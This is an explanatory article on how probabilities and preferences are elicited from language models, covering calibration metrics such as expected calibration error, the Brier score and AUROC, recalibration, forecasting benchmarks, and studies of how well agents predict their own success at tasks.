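# Eliciting calibrated probabilities from language models, and whether unstable preferences undermine them

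## Probabilities, preferences and how a language model can be asked for them

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user can ask how likely it is that rain will fall tomorrow, that a historical date is correct or that a piece of software has a bug, and the model will write a percentage. Elicitation is any procedure for obtaining a probability or a preference from a model, whether directly or indirectly. People who build or use models want these probabilities to help them decide whether to check an answer, act on a forecast or hand over a piece of work. Most of the concepts come from the study of forecasting, which compares probabilities with what later happens, and decision theory, which connects probabilities with choices.

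### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, as Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

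P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1))

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it. Even a short answer may contain several tokens. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), "heads" is a single token while "tails" splits into "t" and "ails", so the probability of "tails" is the probability of "t" multiplied by the probability of "ails" given "t".

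The program can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls the random draws. At temperature 1 they follow the model's probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens more strongly. With random draws, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network on a very large body of text so that it gives as much probability as possible to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights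 of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages, answers in two sentences.

Those later stages are called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict the human judgments and scores the responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the responses instead of relying on human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists typical checks: whether the answer to a mathematical problem matched, whether the software tests passed, and whether the agent found the fact.

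Pretraining ties token probabilities to frequencies in text. If "Monday" follows some phrase in a fifth of its occurrences, predicting 0.2 scores best in training. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning reward whole responses, so token probabilities afterwards also reflect what earned a reward. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) saw this kind of effect in their RLHF models, whose probabilities at first matched actual frequencies poorly. A simple change of temperature corrected much of the mismatch on several tests.

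### Credence, preference and utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, Titelbaum treats "credence", "degree of belief" and "degree of confidence" as names for the same attitude. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is more likely than not but would not be shocked if it stayed dry. Researchers dispute whether language models have credences, and a model can write "70%" whether or not it has any.

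According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent prefers A to B if it takes A to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. The standard theory assumes that the agent can compare any two options (completeness) and that if it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A (transitivity). Revealed preference theory, popular among economists, identifies a preference with a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose, while most philosophers regard it as a judgment that explains the choice. Experiments on language models can follow either view. Researchers can ask a model which option it prefers, which gives a stated preference, or infer a revealed preference from the options it picks.

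A ranking gives only the order of outcomes, so decision theorists use gambles to measure the distances between them. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set the value of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offer the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes. If the traveller is indifferent between the trip and the lottery when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a value of 0.75. These values form a utility function. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative distances between outcomes are not.

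A probability and a utility function together fix a choice. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models contracts for small programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it failed; refusing cost nothing. Suppose the probability of success is 0.6 and utility simply equals dollars. Then:

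expected utility of accepting = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

Refusing is worth 0, so accepting is the better choice under the theory. If the probability of success stays at 0.6 but a lost dollar counts twice as much as a gained one, the sum becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, and refusing is better. Refusing is also better if utility equals dollars and the probability of success is only 0.4. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell a low probability from a strong dislike of losses, so inferring probabilities from choices requires some knowledge of preferences.

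### What the probability is about

Suppose a model has named Canberra as the capital of Australia, and a researcher asks it how likely that answer is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues use P(True) to mean the probability that a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. They point out that although the answer is the model's own, its correctness is a fact about the outside world. A perfectly consistent reasoner would assign the same probability to "Canberra" being the right answer as to Canberra being the capital, no matter who proposed the answer. Chat models can fail to do this. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which a chat model was more confident in its own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user.

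A forecast doesn't require a proposed answer. A model can be asked for the probability that it will rain in Cardiff tomorrow, an outcome that the model's behaviour doesn't affect and that nobody knows yet. A researcher can check an answer such as "Canberra" against a key immediately, but has to wait a day to score the forecast.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without seeing a proposed answer. The correct value is the share of the model's own answers, sampled at temperature 1, that are right. If a model answers a trivia question correctly in 21 of 30 samples, its P(IK) should be about 0.7. This number describes how reliably the model answers the question, not how likely a particular answer is to be true. Kadavath and colleagues caution that a model could predict P(IK) well by learning how hard questions are in general,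 without learning anything about itself.

Longer work calls for the probability that the model will succeed at a task, such as repairing a program through many edits and test runs. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extend P(IK) to this case and call it P(IS), "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

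An agent here is a model that can act through tools, for example by opening and editing files. The letter I stands for the information available when somebody asks, and it makes a large difference to the probability a model gives for the same event. One of their tasks was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, an agent that could read the code but not run or change it put the chance of success at 45%, because the exact name of a setting was hard to know without an outside reference. After the work, an agent on the same underlying model read the patch, found its logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

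Barkan and colleagues call an estimate made before the attempt in-advance confidence and one made afterwards after-the-fact confidence. A model that writes out hidden reasoning before it replies can solve a short task there and then report its confidence in a finished solution, so they switched hidden reasoning off for their short tasks. An estimate made partway through a task can be of the chance that the latest step was right or the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the chance of eventual success, given the history so far, because long tasks allow many valid routes and a single step often has no correct version to compare it with. *Blind Spots* (2026) lists the decisions that depend on success probabilities: how many turns to allow, how much effort to spend, and whether to pass the task to a stronger model.

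### One question, three numbers

A model's probability can come from three sources, which the question about Australia illustrates with invented figures. The simplest is a stated probability, also called verbalized confidence, which the model writes in its reply. Kim and Kang's prompt tells the model to give its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. In the Australia example, the model writes "Canberra" and "0.9". Some researchers ask for words instead of digits. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each of which stands for a tenth of the scale.

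A token probability comes from the model's output layer, not from its written reply. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. They then look up the probabilities of the two replies and rescale them to sum to 1. If "True" has probability 0.60, "False" has 0.15 and other tokens share the rest, the proposed answer gets a probability of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. For multiple-choice questions they do the same with the letters A to D. Another method skips the true-or-false question and uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. The product of these probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so Kim and Kang use the geometric mean. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

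To measure a sampled frequency, the researcher asks the plain question twenty times, each time in a new conversation so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. If the model answers "Canberra" fourteen times and "Sydney" six times, the sampled frequency of "Canberra" is 0.7.

So one model has given three different probabilities for one question, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, without any error in the procedure. Gaps between real measurements can be much wider. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that in a group of small models, the average stated probability was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the average token probability on the same items.

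This is partly because the probability of an answer's tokens is the probability of one particular wording. Kadavath and colleagues note that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question but compete for the same probability. A model can therefore put nearly all its probability on Washington and still give each wording only a modest share. Lettered options remove most of this problem because each answer is then a single token.

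The token probability of an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, and measured the probability of each same answer after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too, so a simple rescaling would not convert one set of probabilities into the other. Most of the change in ranking appeared once the prompt included an instruction to give only a short guess. This is likely because a chat model without that instruction tends to reply in a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a bare "Canberra" even when the sentence would have given Canberra as the answer.

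A stated probability is made of tokens too. According to *ConfTuner* (2025), a model that writes "80%" has a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 100, and "80" is the one it output. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses that distribution. It starts the model's confidence with "0.", reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits and uses them as weights to average the digits' values, counting each digit as the middle of its range (7 as 0.75, 8 as 0.85). If 7, 8 and 9 have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.86, although the most likely digit is 8. This average comes from the token probabilities of the model's rating of its answer, not those of the answer itself. The rating may carry information that the answer's wording lacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes research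 in which a model's internal activity near the answer accounted for differences in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not explain.

Sampled frequency also differs from the others because it measures how much the output varies, which need not reflect belief. A weather forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain who has to answer yes or no will sensibly say yes every time, so the frequency of "yes" will be 1 even though the credence is 0.7. Wrong answers can be just as consistent, since a model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it in all twenty conversations.

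In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) compared how well a language model describes a probability with how well it acts one out. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to output 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise, repeating the request 100 separate times for each of 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. When the prompt mentioned only the probability of a 1, the share of ones missed its target by about 0.25 on average. A better wording halved the error. The same model was good at rejecting wrong probabilities when shown flips generated by ordinary software. We therefore can't assume that a model that can describe a probability correctly will also answer with that frequency. The result does not show that sampled frequencies are useless for factual questions, because a coin flip involves no fact for the model to know or not know.

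The numbers differ more when the model reasons in writing before it answers. If it concludes in its reasoning that Australia's capital must be Canberra, the token "Canberra" may then have a probability close to 1. Xiao and colleagues point out that this probability is conditional on the reasoning. Another run might have concluded that the capital was Sydney, and only repeated sampling would reveal that.

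### Accuracy and guidance

Probabilities elicited from a language model are calibrated if they match how often the claims come true, so that claims given a probability of 70% come true about 70% of the time. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex were overconfident when they reviewed finished patches. They put the chance of success at 73% on average, but only 35% of the patches worked.

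The other question is whether the model acts on the probabilities it states. A model could state well-calibrated probabilities and ignore them when choosing, or it could act consistently on probabilities that are poorly calibrated. Barkan and colleagues found the latter. Their models' decisions to accept or refuse contracts were roughly what expected utility theory recommends given the probabilities the models had stated, but those probabilities were too high. However, they had to estimate the models' utilities from the same decisions, so the finding depends on the models having preferences steady enough to estimate. If a model's preferences change with the wording of the offer or the order of the options, it is much less clear what its choices reveal about its probabilities.

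## What calibration measures, what it misses and how current models score

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Let p be the probability that a model gives to a claim, and let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value x that it uses:

P(Y = 1 | p = x) = x

No real test can check calibration separately at every probability a model might give. A model may use 0.83 only twice in a thousand answers, and two outcomes are too few to estimate a frequency. Researchers therefore group answers with similar probabilities into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the average probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that perfect calibration lies on the diagonal.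 An overconfident model's points fall below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, accₖ the share of those that are correct and confₖ their average probability. If a model answers 100 questions, states 95% every time and gets 80 right, all the answers fall in one bin and the ECE is |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15. A model that stated 65% every time and got 80 right would have the same ECE, because the formula uses only the size of the gap, not its direction. Many papers therefore also report overconfidence, the average probability minus the share correct, which would be +0.15 for the first model and −0.15 for the second.

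ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 60% to 50 answers and 80% to another 50, and gets 35 right in each group. In a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average probability and the share correct are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. With bins 0.1 wide, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE. If every answer has its own bin, the share correct in each bin is either 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated model whose probabilities are all close to 0.7 would then have a gap of about 0.3 for each right answer and 0.7 for each wrong one, giving an ECE of about 0.42. ECE values from two papers are comparable only if the bins and the numbers of answers are similar.

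### The Brier score and discrimination

A forecaster can have an ECE of 0 without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 60 of 100 events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 60% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Forecaster B gives 50 of the events a 90% chance, and 45 of them happen. B gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 of them happen. B is also perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are far more informative because they show which events are more likely.

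The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, does distinguish A from B. Lower is better:

BS = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A: (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24

B: (45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.15

Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, split the score into three parts, following a paper that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

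BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ (pₖ − ōₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ (ōₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō (1 − ō)

Group k contains the events given probability pₖ. The share of them that happened is ōₖ, and ō is the share for all events. Reliability measures calibration and, despite its name, is better when lower. Resolution is high when ōₖ varies widely between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen.

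For A and B, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and reliability is 0. A has only one group, so its resolution is 0. The event rate in each of B's groups differs from the overall rate by 0.3, so B's resolution is 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. A third forecaster, C, sorts the events exactly as B does but says 100% where B says 90% and 50% where B says 30%. C's probabilities are too high for both groups, but C still has a better Brier score than A.

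| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B: 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| C: 100% or 50% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 | 0.81 |

The last column shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the usual measure of discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was assigned a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. B gives the higher probability to the event that happened in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them and ties in 750, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. C ranks the events in the same order, so its AUROC is the same. A ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

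Li and colleagues' results for Claude Opus show why the split is useful. The model's Brier score improved from 0.207 on prediction-market questions that resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.193 on questions that resolved from mid-2025. But its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, meaning it was worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The Brier score still improved because calibration was better (reliability fell from 0.023 to 0.012) and because the newer outcomes were more lopsided, which lowered uncertainty from 0.233 to 0.215.

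### New questions and recalibration

Calibration depends on both the model and the questions. A model that always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if it gets 80% of them right. On a harder set where it gets half right, its ECE is 0.3. Errors can also cancel within one set. If half the questions are on history and half on law, and the model gets 90% of the history questions and 70% of the law questions right, it looks perfectly calibrated overall but is overconfident on law.

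C's errors are systematic, so a simple rule (replace 100% with 90%, and 50% with 30%) would turn C into B. Recalibration finds such a rule from questions with known answers and applies it to new ones. The common method is Platt scaling, which works on the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(new p) = a × logit(p) + b

Values of a above 1 push probabilities away from 50%, values between 0 and 1 pull them towards it, and b shifts them all up or down. With a = √3 and b = 0, 70% becomes 81% and 30% becomes 19%. Temperature scaling divides the scores from the model's output layer by a constant before the softmax. For yes-or-no questions, this is equivalent to Platt scaling with b = 0.

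If a is positive, the formula never changes which of two claims has the higher probability, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted the formula separately for each model and scientific domain. In four models not trained for the task, calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11 and the Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102. No model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003. In three models trained for the task, the Brier score fell by only 0.001 to 0.007, since they had less miscalibration to remove.

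The fitted rule is also specific to the set of questions it was fitted on. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that calibration learned on validation data carried over to test data, which is encouraging, but carrying over to a new subject is much harder. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that a single formula assumes errors are uniform across a task, so it fits separate formulas to clusters of similar programming problems. This requires enough solved examples in every cluster.

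### How models score on future events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts. Its market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet or forecast on events, and software generates its dataset questions from sources such as economic time series. ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty and converted so that a perfect forecast scores 100% and an uninformed guess scores 50%.

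An earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best model and extrapolated parity to November 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably reached it. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests found no clear difference, but they don't show that there is none. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the different questions.

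Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. However, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that forecasters on these questions receive the market price. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. A program that repeated the price would therefore outscore most entrants, and its good calibration would come from the traders.

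The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots (programs built on language models) with its best human forecasters (Pros). In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of these, and the bots did not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared their combined forecast with that of the Pros. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. Both 2026 scores are too close to 0 to show which team was better. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots came close to matching the Pros.

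Models do much worse without news or search. Li and colleagues gave four Claude and two Qwen models only the wording of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the newer half, the Claude models had Brier scores from 0.183 to 0.192. Predicting the overall share of "yes" outcomes for every question, as forecaster A does, scored about 0.216. The larger Qwen model was about level with that baseline (0.210) and the smaller one was worse (0.234). Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. This result may not hold for systems that can search, and all six models were at least several months old when the paper appeared.

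Researchers disagree about whether models hedge towards 50% or overstate their confidence, and the answer probably varies with the system. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lukas Nel in which frontier models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. In Li and colleagues' own data, the Claude models made increasingly similar errors on newer events, which the researchers attribute to shared hedging towards the base rate. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker over 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

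Recalibration helps modestly here. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The first figure is about half of the Claude models' lead over the base rate in Li and colleagues' test. But recalibration makes forecasts worse when it corrects for the wrong error. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) assumed, as earlier work had suggested, that models hedge, and pushed every averaged forecast away from 50% with *a* fixed at √3. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

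Some bot makers cap their forecasts, for instance at 97%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 38% of prize winners in the autumn 2025 tournament did this, and those who did tended to score higher. This is probably because a bot can lose more points on one misread question at 99.9% than it gains from many correct forecasts at that level.

### Leaked answers and short horizons

Many studies save time by asking about events that have already happened. This is called backtesting, and it works only if the model has no access to the outcome. A model may have read about the event in training, or a search may return an article updated afterwards. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to ignore known outcomes differed by 52% from those of models that didn't know the outcomes.

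A model can get an impressive score because a few of the outcomes leaked into its training data. In Li and colleagues' test, a forecaster who knew 15% of the outcomes and gave the base rate for the rest would score about 0.85 × 0.216 = 0.184, level with the best Claude model. Leaks were possible in this test because Li and colleagues treat events after 30 June 2025 as new to all four Claude models, yet list later training cutoffs for three of them. 480 questions resolved between the cutoffs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5, so leaks probably did not raise its score much. Training data is most likely to cover prominent events, and in the older half of the questions the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on obscure ones. On newer events they did worse on the heavily traded markets, which is some evidence that they had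 memorized some of the older outcomes.

Live tests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use questions about events that have not happened yet, so no answers can leak, but their horizons are short. Metaculus's spring tournament covered events up to May 2026, and ForecastBench ranks new systems on a preliminary board after about ten days and on its main board after 50. Most things change little over a few weeks, so forecasters can safely give probabilities near 0 or 1. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters had a Brier score of roughly 0.039 on market questions, against 0.059 for the best AI system at the time. A calibrated forecaster who gave 96% to everything would score 0.038. Absolute scores on such questions therefore depend mostly on how predictable the questions are.

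Early scores can also come from an unrepresentative sample. The question "Will the company file for a stock-market listing before December?" can resolve in October only if the answer is yes, so a ranking made in October includes too many events that happened. Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did in April.

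Calibration over weeks is weak evidence of calibration over decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two commercial systems how likely US respiratory infections were to halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may share the same mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040. Good results on ordinary questions also may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025.

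### How well models predict their own success

The first of three experiments by Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each task in one attempt, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. All the models still overestimated their success rate, although most had an AUROC above 0.5. More capable Llama and GPT models did not predict their success better than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, but most Claude models were worse than several Llama and GPT models at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

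The second experiment used the $1 contracts described earlier. Each model received nine offers, one at a time, and could see its previous attempts, results and profits. To control the odds, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and arranged them in all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later. The next task always had a 50% chance of being solvable, whatever had come before. A model that accepted or refused every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

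Even after eight contracts, every model's average prediction was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose because it began accepting only contracts to which it gave a higher probability of success, which screened out more failures. Its AUROC did not improve, and its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. The experiment leaves out tasks that only some models could solve, so the solvable and unsolvable tasks are probably easier to tell apart than in ordinary work.

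The third experiment tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 longer repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its probability of eventually succeeding. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence on tasks they would fail slowly caught up. Models that reason before replying did no better than the others.

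Trent Cash and colleagues found a similar failure to learn from results in an older experiment. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right. Human participants were also overconfident beforehand, but they lowered their estimates afterwards.

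Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on 100 harder repair jobs, both before the work and as reviewers of the finished patch:

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models discriminated slightly better before they saw a patch. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to rank tasks.

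Kaddour and colleagues also had agents assess unfinished work. Confidence fell over time, the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues found for the Sonnet models. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The fall was about as large for successful attempts as for failures, so it did little to distinguish them. A difference in setup may explain the conflicting results. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent and prompted it to look for signs of confusion.

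Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a patch that failed 85%, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would drop the new data and gave the patch 25%. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered estimates by nearly the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary estimates lowered the ECE to 0.01, but the AUROC was still about 0.58. Like forecaster A's estimates, the rescaled ones are right on average but nearly useless for deciding which patch to check. For Claude, the instruction lowered estimates by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, which suggests a real gain in discrimination, though the sample is too small to be sure.

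Overconfidence persists in tests from October 2026. *Blind Spots* gave models only the descriptions of tasks in a computer terminal and asked how likely they were to complete them. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average prediction exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

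*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns against pooling the estimates from all steps of all tasks into one score. Suppose long attempts usually fail and an agent's confidence falls with every step. Late steps then have both low confidence and a low success rate, so the pooled AUROC looks good even if, at any given step, the agent cannot tell attempts that will fail from those that will succeed. Differences in difficulty between tasks can inflate the score in the same way.

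A model's internal activity may predict its success at a task better than its output does. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained predictors on the internal activity of three small open models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. These predictors did better than methods that use only the generated text or its token probabilities.

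## Ways of getting a probability out of a model

Methods for eliciting a probability differ in the access they need. Anyone who can send a prompt can ask a model for a percentage or ask the same question repeatedly. Reading token probabilities requires an interface that returns them, which many commercial models lack, and reading internal activity requires the model's weights. Methods also differ in how many times the model has to run, and some must first be fitted to questions whose answers the researcher already knows.

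Researchers usually compare methods on factual questions. TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short answers, and SimpleQA contains harder ones chosen to challenge frontier models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. GSM8K contains school math problems.

Most of the methods date from 2022 to 2024. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022 and found that token probabilities were generally well calibrated on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. *DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) describes the later findings. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained with RLHF could state probabilities that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that stated probabilities were still often too high. Newer work confirms this overconfidence and also finds that stated probabilities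 are often worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### A direct request for a percentage

Prompting a model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 takes one run and requires only the model's text output. This method also works for forecasts and for estimating the chance of success at a task.

The main weakness, apart from overconfidence, is that models use very few of the available numbers. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 to half the questions in 12 datasets. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, testing GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Its three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of the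 total, and multiples of 5 made up 89% to 97%.

GPT-5.2 gave a confidence rating of 95 more often than any other, and 85% of those answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those were right. A user who wanted to accept only the half of Gemini's answers with the highest confidence could not select them from these ratings, because more than half are tied at 100.

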